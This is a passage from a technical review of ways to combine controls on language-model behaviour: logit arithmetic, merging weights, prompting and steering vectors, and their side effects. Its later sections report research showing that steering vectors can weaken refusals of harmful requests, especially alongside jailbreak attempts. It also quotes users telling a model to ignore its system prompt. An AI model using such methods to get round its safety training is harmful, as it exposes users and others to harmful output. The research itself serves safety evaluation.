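Early methods differ mainly in where the factors come from. PPLM (2020) is closest to steering, since it changes the activations at each token along the gradient of an attribute classifier. GeDi (2020) uses a small language model trained on labelled text and compares how probable each token is under the wanted and unwanted labels. FUDGE (2021) uses a classifier that predicts from unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. DExperts (2021) divides a token's probability under a small model tuned on wanted text by its probability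 under one tuned on unwanted text.

Bayes' rule justifies multiplying the language model's probabilities by a classifier's output, since P(text | attribute) ∝ P(text) · P(attribute | text). Multiplying by the outputs of two classifiers is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far, which is unlikely for linked attributes such as warmth and sycophancy.

### Language model arithmetic

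Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, put many of these methods into one framework. Given several next-token distributions q₁ to qₙ with weights λ₁ to λₙ, they look for the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of its KL divergences from all of them. The solution is a weighted average of log-probabilities:

log p′ = (λ₁ log q₁ + … + λₙ log qₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) + constant

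The distributions can come from one model given different system prompts, such as a formal one and a cheerful one, so no training is needed. A negative weight steers the output away from an attribute. Because the weighted sum is divided by the total of the weights, each new distribution weakens the others, as averaging does with steering vectors. Adding a classifier doesn't weaken them, because its weight isn't included in that total.

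Averaging logarithms also sharply lowers a token's probability when just one model gives it a very low probability. If two equally weighted models give a token 0.01% and 25%, it gets only 0.5% before rescaling. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore add a *union* operator, which takes the larger of the two probabilities, here 25%. In one of their examples, a prompt asking for a character both human and alien produced only an alien, and the ordinary average produced mostly a human. The union produced a character with traits of both.

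They tested two formulas on 1,000 instructions, with three adjustable attributes in each, including formality, simplicity and positive sentiment. They raised one attribute's weight at a time and left the others at 1. That attribute generally increased in proportion to its share of the total weight. Perplexity never exceeded 6.2, compared with at most 4.8 for the individual prompted models. But each attribute is plotted only against its own weight, so we can't tell how much the other attributes weakened. Low perplexity also doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge.

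### The best combination for several rewards

If developers tuned the models in a particular way, the weighted product is more than a convenient rule. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove results for models that developers trained to earn a high reward without moving far from a common base model. The reward R(y) is a score for a complete reply y. With the usual KL penalty, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

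(average reward) − β · KL(π‖p)

where p is the base model and β sets the size of the penalty. Up to a constant, this equals −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution

pᵢ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)

so the maximum is at π = pᵢ. If the reward is instead a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ, the same argument gives

p*(y) ∝ p(y) · exp((w₁R₁(y) + … + wₙRₙ(y))/β)

No one needs to know the rewards to compute this. The formula for pᵢ implies that exp(Rᵢ/β) is proportional to pᵢ/p. Substituting gives

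p*(y) ∝ p(y) · (p₁(y)/p(y))^w₁ · … · (pₙ(y)/p(y))^wₙ = p₁(y)^w₁ · … · pₙ(y)^wₙ

The base model's probabilities cancel out when the weights add up to 1, so the optimum for the weighted reward is the weighted product of the tuned models. Changing the weights requires no new training run.

The three-token example also works for three complete replies. If the first reward is β ln 2, 0 and −β ln 2 for the three replies, and the second is the reverse, the tuned models have the probabilities in the middle two rows of the table, and their equally weighted product is again the base model. This time the cancellation is correct, because the two rewards add up to zero for every reply and the penalty is smallest at the base model.

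When the weights add up to 1, two equally weighted rewards each act at half strength. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) vary the strength of a single tuned model by combining the base model's token probabilities, p, with the tuned model's, p₁, as p^(1−λ) · p₁^λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and λ above 1 exaggerates the tuning. At λ = 10, one of their sample replies ran words together and lost coherence, so excessive strength can damage text with this method, as it does with steering vectors.

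Shi and colleagues also used their method, multi-objective decoding, to combine three public models tuned for coding, safety and general answer quality. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GSM is a set of school mathematics problems, and lower toxicity scores are better.

| Model, or weights (coding, safety, quality) | BBH | GSM | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
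| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Combined (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Combined (0.57, 0.10, 0.33) | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 35.4 |
| Combined (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

All three combinations beat every source model at reasoning, but the nearly equal weights made coding worse than in any source model. This may be because multiplying probabilities favours compromises. If one model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 45% and 50%, the equally weighted product is highest for the middle token, which neither model ranks first. Such compromises may still read well in prose, but mixing two correct programs may produce one that doesn't run. The derivation also doesn't strictly cover this test, because the 7B and 13B models are not tuned versions of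 one common base model.

### Why working token by token is only approximate

The derivation concerns complete replies, and nobody can list every possible reply to rescale their probabilities. Practical methods apply the weighted product to one token at a time. This leaves out part of the correct calculation. The exact probability of the next token is proportional to

(the weighted product for that token) × (the sum of the weighted products over all possible continuations)

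The second factor is large when the models give similar probabilities to each continuation, and small when they don't. Suppose a warm model and an honest model both start a reply with "I" or "Oh", with 50% each. After "I", both models always produce the same continuation. After "Oh", there are two possible continuations, and each model gives 90% to a different one and 10% to the other. With equal weights, the second factor is 1 after "I" but √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6 after "Oh". The correct probabilities are therefore 62.5% for "I" and 37.5% for "Oh". The token-by-token rule gives 50% each, so it too often starts a reply that the two models would continue differently.

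*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) shows the same problem in GPT-2. Chan, Liu and colleagues combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to get people who were both. The token-by-token product gave too much weight to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-string product, but at only 0.090 with the token-by-token product. This is one pair of prompts, chosen to illustrate the problem, in a small, old model.

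Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial texts in parallel. It weights each text by how likely it is under the combined models, then replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. The result approaches the whole-string product as the number of texts grows, but each additional text requires more computation from every model.

The simple rule can still work well when the models are similar. Liu and colleagues compared it with models retrained at different penalties on a summarisation task, and a judge generally preferred the two at similar rates, even for λ above 1. But they combined a base model with a single tuned version of it. Next-token probabilities may differ much more between two models tuned for competing attributes.

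### Adding or averaging weights

*Task vectors*, introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), apply plain addition to the model's weights. If θ₀ holds the base model's weights and θᵢ the weights after fine-tuning for attribute i, the task vector is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and the combined model is

θ = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the parameters of models tuned for different rewards: θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ, where the λᵢ add up to 1. Writing each θᵢ as θ₀ + τᵢ gives the same formula, with αᵢ = λᵢ. Both methods need one training run per attribute, but none for a new combination.

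There is no obvious reason why averaging two models' weights should work. For example, an attention layer multiplies two sets of weights together. If these weights are 2 and 3 in one model and −2 and −3 in an otherwise identical model, both products are 6 and the models behave the same. Averaging the weights gives 0 and 0, so the product becomes 0. Shi and colleagues use this kind of sign change to show that averaging can fail even when the models work well separately.

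Such mismatches are unlikely when the models are fine-tuned from the same starting point, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. For small changes, the logits respond almost linearly to the weights, so a model with averaged weights produces roughly the average of the separate models' logits. This approximates the weighted product while running only one model. Rame and colleagues call the condition for success *linear mode connectivity*. It requires the averaged model to score at least as high, on every reward, as the average of the separate models' scores. If one model scores 8 for warmth and another scores 4, their equal average must score at least 6. Rame and colleagues report that this condition fails for models trained separately from scratch.

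In two summarisation tests with LLaMA-7B, averaging came close to retraining on weighted rewards. On a measure of distance from the ideal trade-off, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining 0.340 in one test, and 1.176 and 1.186 in the other. These combinations were fairly easy, since completeness and factual accuracy are both part of a good summary.

Shi and colleagues found a larger gap between averaging model weights and combining probabilities. With equal preference weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than rewarded soups. When they set the preference weights to 5 and −4, decoding still produced readable text, while the merged model repeated one word. The small-change argument no longer applies that far from the base model.

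*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) gives a stricter condition for adding task vectors. Under this condition, called *weight disentanglement*, each vector changes the model only on inputs from its own task. The experiments use image-and-text models, where different tasks can have different inputs. Behavioural attributes such as warmth and conciseness have to act on the same replies, so they may rarely meet this condition.

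### How weight differences conflict

Two task vectors conflict wherever one raises a weight and the other lowers it. The TIES method first sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. For each remaining weight, it picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes with that sign. If three vectors change a weight by +0.5, −0.1 and −0.2, TIES keeps +0.5 and drops the other two. DARE instead drops a random share of each vector's changes, so fewer changes affect the same weight, and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a drop rate of 50%, it doubles the changes that remain.

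Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested these methods on the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, once for a high and once for a low level of each trait, with 10,000 dialogues per run. GPT-4o scored the traits in interview answers. With one vector, the correlation between strength and trait score was above 0.9. With five vectors at once, the average correlations were:

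| Method | Interview scores | Language of self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of task vectors | 0.575 | 0.180 |
| Plain addition with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 |
| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.289 |

Sun and colleagues blame interference for the drop in correlation from 0.9, because the vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3. But they varied the strength of single vectors from 0.1 to 2.0 and of combined vectors only from 0.1 to 0.4, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation even without interference. Prompting did clearly better in the interviews, but not in the self-descriptions, where a word-counting program measured the traits and every correlation was low.

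They chose the narrow range to protect capability. With one vector, scores on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, stayed stable up to strength 2.0. With five, scores fell once the vectors' total strength exceeded 2.0, which limited each trait to 0.4 if all were equally strong. The test doesn't show whether knowledge or mathematical ability declined at lower strengths.

The personality vectors also contain more than personality. Subtracting a vector for low agreeableness should raise the model's agreeableness score, but the score fell from 4.24 to 3.60 out of 5. Scores fell for all five traits, although the accompanying text describes an increase. Some of the altered models answered that an AI has no feelings. All the vectors come from training on similar dialogues, so subtracting any of them probably also removes some of the model's ability to talk like a person.

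### Orthogonal task vectors can still fail

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The two task vectors (the changes that tuning made to the model's weights) were almost exactly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. The researchers merged the two copies, weighting them equally. The results below are percentages.

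| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Tuned to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Tuned to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Average of the two | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Every merge preserved refusal but lost grading. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal vector being four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. That explanation fits TIES well, because TIES resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favour of the refusal vector. It explains less about the plain average, which contains exactly half of the grading vector regardless of the refusal vector's length. Grading may fail at half strength, but the experiment did not check this by testing a model with half of the grading vector and no other vector.

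A second run supports this doubt. It cut the refusal data from 262,000 examples to 9,000, to match the grading data, which greatly reduced the number of large weight changes. The plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. TIES with DARE reached 20.0%, but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The two behaviours also conflict, because a model that refuses a harmful prompt has not graded it. The researchers did not test general knowledge or reasoning, so the results do not show how merging affected the model's other abilities.

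Behaviours can also conflict during training, before any merging. *Mix Data or Merge Models* (2025) found that tuning for helpfulness also improved honesty and harmlessness, but tuning for either honesty or harmlessness weakened the other. It presents merging as a good alternative to training on mixed data. A 2026 survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describes interpolating between a helpful model and a harmless one to choose a trade-off for each use, which assumes that the two goals conflict.

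### Several models per token, or one merged model

Combining probabilities requires computing every distribution at every token. Liu and colleagues note that using two models doubles both the time and the memory. The method uses less memory when the distributions come from one model with different prompts, or when each tuned model is a small set of added weights on a shared base.

*Speculative sampling* can recover much of the time. One part of the formula drafts several tokens, and the other parts then check the whole draft in a single pass each, which takes much less time than generating the tokens one by one. The software redraws a rejected token in a way that leaves the final probabilities unchanged. Dekoninck and colleagues measured the time per token for Llama-2-13b-Chat with different prompts:

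| Distributions combined | Ordinary sampling | Speculative sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 23 ms |
| 2 | 48–49 ms | 30–33 ms |
| 4 | 97 ms | 43–46 ms |

With speculative sampling, generating text from four combined distributions takes about twice as long as from one, instead of four times as long. The saving shrinks as a control gets stronger, because the combined distribution moves further from the one used to draft tokens, and more of the drafted tokens are rejected. Speculative sampling can't speed up classifiers in this way. Running a classifier on every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so the method runs it only on the most likely tokens.

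A merged model generates text as fast as a single model and needs no more memory, however many task vectors went into it. Liu and colleagues tried averaging weights as a less compute-intensive substitute for combining logits, and it worked, but not as well. Merging also fixes the control strengths before generation starts. If 1,000 users want different mixtures of warmth and formality, a provider must store 1,000 merged models or rebuild the weights between requests. If the provider combines probabilities instead, all the users can share the same models, and each request only has to specify a few strengths, which can change during a reply.

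## Writing several requirements into the prompt

The simplest way to get a warm reply that doesn't flatter is to ask for both in the prompt. This needs no access to activations, token probabilities or weights, so it works even with models available only through a provider's interface. Adding an attribute takes a sentence instead of a dataset, and the sentence can state how the requirements relate, such as "Be warm, but correct any false belief about medication." A sum of two vectors can't express that condition. Any other control has to beat prompting to justify the extra work, and in tests by Kang's team, simply adding vectors did not do so when controlling language and conciseness together. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes prompting as a baseline because it is flexible and simple.

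An instruction changes the same activations that a steering vector does. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took replies that models had written under an instruction, ran each reply through the model with and without that instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a fixed vector adds the same change at every token. When a prompt contains two requirements, the model computes its activations from both together, whereas an engineer who combines two steering vectors adds changes that were measured separately.

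### Two attributes on a five-level scale

Writing two requirements into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model can meet both. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models by requesting a given level, from 0 to 4, of one attribute or of two at once. The pairs were humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, which users should be able to set separately. The models wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into text, with 75 test items for each task.

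GPT-4.1 compared the five replies for each item two at a time, and these comparisons gave a ranking. The score is the rank correlation between this ranking and the requested levels. It is 1 if the order matches exactly, 0.9 if two neighbouring replies have swapped places, and about 0 if the order has nothing to do with the request. These are the averages over all six attributes and three tasks:

| Model | One attribute | Two, second at a fixed level | Two, second at random levels |
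|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Labroo and colleagues call the drop a fundamental limitation of naive prompting, but its size depends heavily on the model. Llama lost more than a third of its score and Qwen only about a tenth. Nearly half of Gemma's loss at fixed levels came from clarity, whose score fell from 0.53 to 0.04 when the prompt also specified politeness. Llama could hardly vary clarity even when the prompt specified nothing else (0.21), perhaps because models rarely write unclear text on request.

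A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the steps between replies, so a model can score 1 even if its funniest reply is barely funnier than its driest.

### More requirements at once

Products often need more than two requirements. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten instructions, such as including a keyword or staying under a length limit. They kept the task the same while adding instructions, used only instructions that don't conflict, and checked the replies with a program. The share of replies that met every instruction fell steadily in every model as the number of instructions grew. In one comparison, 57% of replies met all five instructions, and 21% met all ten.

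Compounding explains part of this fall. If ten instructions were equivalent to two independent sets of five, the model would follow all ten in 33% of replies. The measured rate was 21%, which suggests that the model also followed each instruction less reliably, although the larger sets may have contained harder instructions.

A judge model missed much of the decline. When GPT-4o rather than the program graded the replies, 82% passed with five instructions and 66% with ten. Most steering studies rely on judge models, so they may overstate joint success too.

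Extra instructions can also reduce a model's capability. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which a formatting requirement cut one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%. But when Harada and colleagues added up to six style rules to programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly steady.

Models can follow many more requirements if each one is mechanical. Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini with rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, or up to 18 or 19 when the replacements were densest. Following every rule without a mistake is much harder. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and position. According to Kutomanov, once there were 80 rules, almost every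 reply from each of the five models broke at least one, whatever the format.

Real prompts already reach the range that Harada's team tested. The agent instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely follow the longest ones perfectly. The models Harada's team tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may handle more constraints.

### Steering and prompting on summaries

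*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; Findings of EACL 2026) compared steering, prompting and a combination of the two. Thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. For steering, the team made difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and applied them at strengths from −5 to 5. The prompts instead included a request, such as to emphasise optimistic viewpoints.

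In Llama 1B, news summaries written with a neutral prompt had an average sentiment of −0.08, where positive numbers mean positive sentiment. Asking for optimism in the prompt raised this to 0.27. The steering vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, so steering had a larger effect than prompting only at strength 2. Across the study, steering generally gave stronger control than prompting in small models and about the same control in large ones. Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries.

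As steering strength increased, the summaries first included invented facts that suited the attribute, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then repeated words associated with it. Quality dropped substantially above strength 1 for toxicity and above strength 2 for the other attributes. The invented facts are easy to overlook because a summary that contains them can still be fluent and get a high coherence score. Strong steering did less damage to summaries from larger models.

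Adding a matching prompt to a steering vector allowed weaker steering. In Gemma 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 plus the prompt shifted sentiment as much as the vector alone did at about 1.5. Under the quadratic approximation, a third of the strength causes a ninth of the vector's capability loss. Above strength 1, the combination could damage summaries more than steering alone did, so the benefit depends on lowering the strength.

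Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar gain on formatting instructions from IFEval. Across four models, accuracy was 62% to 86% with prompts alone and 83% to 93% with prompts plus a trained steering method at one layer. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. The two controls complement each other because a vector can push the model to divide its reply into sections, while the prompt specifies how many. Both studies combined a prompt with a vector for one attribute at a time, so neither shows how a prompt and several vectors would work together.

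Braun and colleagues also tested a gate that leaves a token unsteered if its activation is already past the mean of the positive examples, measured along the line from the negative mean to the positive mean. In Gemma 4B, the gate reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control. For sentiment in news summaries, the effect fell by 0.12 and the degradation measure by 0.05, compared with steering every token at strength 1. Lowering the strength would also reduce both, and the comparison did not hold control equal, so it doesn't show that the gate gives a better trade-off.

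### AxBench and later steering methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on a much wider range of content. Their benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The model must work a concept into replies to unrelated instructions, such as mentioning programming constructs in an answer about baking a cake. A judge model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, which are combined as in the Overall score of Yang and colleagues. For each steering method and concept, the team chose the best strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

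Prompting had the highest average score, 0.89, ahead of the best fine-tuning method at 0.74 and the best steering method, ReFT-r1, at 0.54. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.24 and sparse autoencoder features 0.17.

Two later methods narrowed or closed the gap. RePS, from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trains a vector to make replies with the concept more probable than ordinary replies when added, and to do the reverse when the concept is removed. The Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) of Heyman and Vandeputte learns a vector z and a gate at every layer, and trains them to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt causes:

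h′ = h + α·max(0, wᵀh + b)·z

The scores below are for concepts from layer 20 of each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| RePS vector | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| PSR at every layer | 0.87 | 1.12 |

The conclusion that prompting beats all steering therefore no longer holds for these two models, although PSR's lead in the smaller one came with noticeably less relevant answers. It has not been overturned for larger models. In Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, prompts scored 1.49 and 1.55, while RePS vectors scored 1.23 and 1.27. Heyman and Vandeputte's AxBench tests included no models above 9 billion parameters.

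In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved on the poor result for sparse autoencoders by using supervision to select and label the features. Their method came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

Later work has also found difference-of-means vectors weak. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on three personality traits, at the coherence that prompting achieved. Difference-of-means vectors added at one layer averaged 29 to 35 out of 100 in three models, while prompts averaged 72 to 96. Many methods for combining controls start from these vectors, so training better vectors might help as much as finding a better way to combine them.

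### When steering might be worth using

Prompts already do well with single attributes. In the test by Labroo and colleagues, Gemma and Qwen averaged at least 0.91 on every attribute except clarity. Prompts leave more room for improvement with two attributes, but the test included no steering method to compare. Steering strength can take any value, which suggests that steering suits fine adjustments. Interference between vectors and a narrow usable range of strengths could easily cancel this advantage.

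Long conversations are a more promising case, because models gradually stop following earlier instructions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations using constraints from real user requests. Across eleven models, accuracy fell between the first and last turns by an average of 26% with one constraint, 38% with three constraints given together, and 63% with three given one by one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% in the same three settings. Some of the decline in other models may have occurred because the researchers kept only a sliding window of any conversation that outgrew a model's context, and that window could exclude the original constraint.

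A steering vector acts at every token, so it can't drop out of the context in this way. But Canaverde and colleagues tested only instructions, and a vector's effects on the text might also build up over 50 turns. Repeating the instructions takes less work than steering. Kutomanov describes a study of 20-turn dialogues in which repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22 points.

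Steering can work better than prompting when users try to cancel a developer's instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS vectors to suppress 20 kinds of content or formatting while users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the vectors scored 0.73 out of 2, compared with 0.28 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it. In a separate test, where users asked for content that included an unwanted concept, the instruction did better, scoring 1.26 against 1.03 for the vectors.

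Steering might also produce attributes that a model won't adopt on request, but prompting works for more attributes than one might expect. In Heyman and Vandeputte's test, prompts elicited all three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) well. At the same coherence, PSR beat prompting by about one point in two Llama models and by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. PSR learns from successful prompts, so it can't be trained this way for an attribute that prompting never elicits.

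Toxic summaries are harder to produce. In the study by Braun and colleagues, prompting had almost no effect on toxicity, and vectors strong enough to produce it often reduced the text to repeated toxic words. In Llama 3B, only combining a prompt with a vector greatly increased toxicity at moderate steering strength. In tests by Kang's team, steering alone generally reduced refusals more than prompting did. Safety training works against both toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, so these results give little reason to expect the same advantage from steering for warmth or conciseness.

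## Effects on behaviour that nobody meant to change

Suppose a therapy assistant runs with a warmth vector that passes every test described so far. Its replies are warmer, a judge model rates them as coherent, and its MMLU accuracy hasn't fallen. The assistant may still have started to flatter patients, or to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. These are *side effects*, changes in behaviours that the engineer did not set out to change. Coherence scores and MMLU don't detect them, because a flattering or harmful reply can be fluent and relevant, and a model that answers test questions correctly can still tell patients what they want to hear.

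### SteeringSafety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark to measure side effects. Its 18 datasets cover:

- *Refusal*: how often the model answers harmful requests.
- *Bias*: agreeing with toxic statements about a group (explicit), and relying on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions (implicit).
- *Hallucination*: contradicting a supplied text (intrinsic), and making unsupported claims (extrinsic).
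- *Social behaviours*: sycophancy, favouring a brand, claiming human traits, and fostering a false friendship to keep the user talking.
- *Reasoning*: science and other exam questions.
- *Epistemic integrity*: believing common misconceptions, and changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted rephrased.
- *Normative judgement*: everyday moral choices and political opinions.

Siu and colleagues count each kind of bias and hallucination separately, which makes nine groups. They steered for five targets, one at a time: less of each kind of bias and hallucination, and fewer refusals. Steering for fewer refusals simulates an attack on the model, not a change developers would want in a product.

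They compared five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Method | How it finds the direction | What it does with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Removes it from the activations at every layer |
| ACE | Difference of means | Resets the activation's position along it to the average of the negative examples |
| CAA | Difference of means on two-option questions | Adds it at one layer, after the user's message |
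| PCA | Main direction of variation in the activations | Adds it at one layer, at every token |
| LAT | Main direction of variation in differences between random pairs | Adds such directions at several layers |

For each method, a search chose the layer and, where the method has one, the strength. It discarded any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence above 0.1. The side-effect score, which Siu and colleagues call *entanglement*, is

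entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

taken over the datasets that the steering did not target. If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, the entanglement is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.5, although the average change is only −0.5. These are the results in percentage points, without political opinions:

| Side effect on | Steering for fewer refusals | Steering for less hallucination | Steering for less bias |
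|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning scores changed by about one point whatever the steering target, while social behaviours changed 4 to 14 times as much. Anyone who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have thought the steering was nearly harmless.

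The score ignores whether a change is good or bad, so Siu and colleagues also separated the two. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful changes also tended to be larger, and made up 84% of the sum of squared changes. The one exception in the table was the effect of fewer refusals on epistemic integrity, which was mostly beneficial.

The first column probably understates the side effects of a method that works, because it averages over all five methods and only DIM and ACE substantially reduced refusals. However, Siu and colleagues measure each change against the unsteered model, so some of the drift may come from disturbing the activations in any direction, rather than from the particular direction used.

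### What "up to 76%" measures

Siu and colleagues report in their abstract that social behaviours degraded by up to 76%. They score these behaviours by the percentage of replies that don't show the problem, and they report side effects as absolute changes. By that convention, the figure means a fall of 76 percentage points, for example from 90% of replies free of sycophancy to 14%.

It is also the worst case among many combinations of model, method, target and behaviour, so the averages in the table better indicate what an engineer should expect. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, and GPT-4o, which judges these behaviours, agrees with human raters less than the judges for refusal and extrinsic hallucination do. Siu and colleagues advise reading the results for these behaviours as trends.

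The political results are harder to predict. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 25 points to the right or 28 to the left, depending on the model. Llama and Gemma often gave no valid answer to these questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The shifts are therefore based on which option was more probable, and a user might not see them in the text.

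Two vectors for the same attribute can also have different side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against extrinsic hallucination with a PCA vector also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but doing so with a CAA vector increased intrinsic hallucination. An engineer who replaces one vector with another therefore has to repeat the side-effect tests, even if the new vector controls the attribute equally well.

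### Whether conditional steering helped

When Siu and colleagues then removed the limit on KL divergence, entanglement often more than doubled. In a third setting, they again used no limit but added the gate described earlier, which tests the prompt against a threshold.

For refusals, the gated version was as effective as steering without the limit, and its side effects were close to those of steering with the limit. For hallucination, the gated version was usually the most effective of the three and added only minor side effects. It did worse for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the gate opened when it should have stayed closed. Even with a gate, steering Llama-3.1-8B against intrinsic hallucination made it answer more harmful requests, agree more often with toxic statements and make worse moral choices.

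The gate therefore mostly strengthened the intended effect, with about the same side effects as the simple limit. It can prevent side effects only on prompts where it stays closed. It stays closed on most of SteeringSafety's side-effect prompts, because a test of sycophancy looks nothing like a test of hallucination. The benchmark gives much less information about replies written while the gate is open. A therapy assistant may need warmth in nearly every reply, in which case the gate would almost always be open and would prevent few side effects.

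### Weakened refusals

Steering vectors for attributes that have nothing to do with safety can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors for behaviours such as openness, sycophancy and coordination with other AI systems. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were largest when the request also included a simple attempt to get around the model's safety training. Without one, they were typically below 15 points.

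A steering vector's direction predicted its effect on refusals much better than the meaning of the attribute it controlled, which was an unreliable guide. More sycophancy generally weakened refusals, as one might expect, but more coordination with other AI systems strengthened them. Earlier work had identified a direction in the residual stream that largely controls refusal, and Li and colleagues compared each steering vector with it. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the two had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the change in harmful requests answered, so vectors that pointed away from refusal weakened it. The smallest model showed no such link (correlation 0.15).

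Even a small overlap can matter, including a similarity of −0.1, which would look negligible in a comparison of two steering vectors. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fitted line implies that lowering the similarity by 0.1 adds about 19 percentage points per unit of strength, compared with about 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

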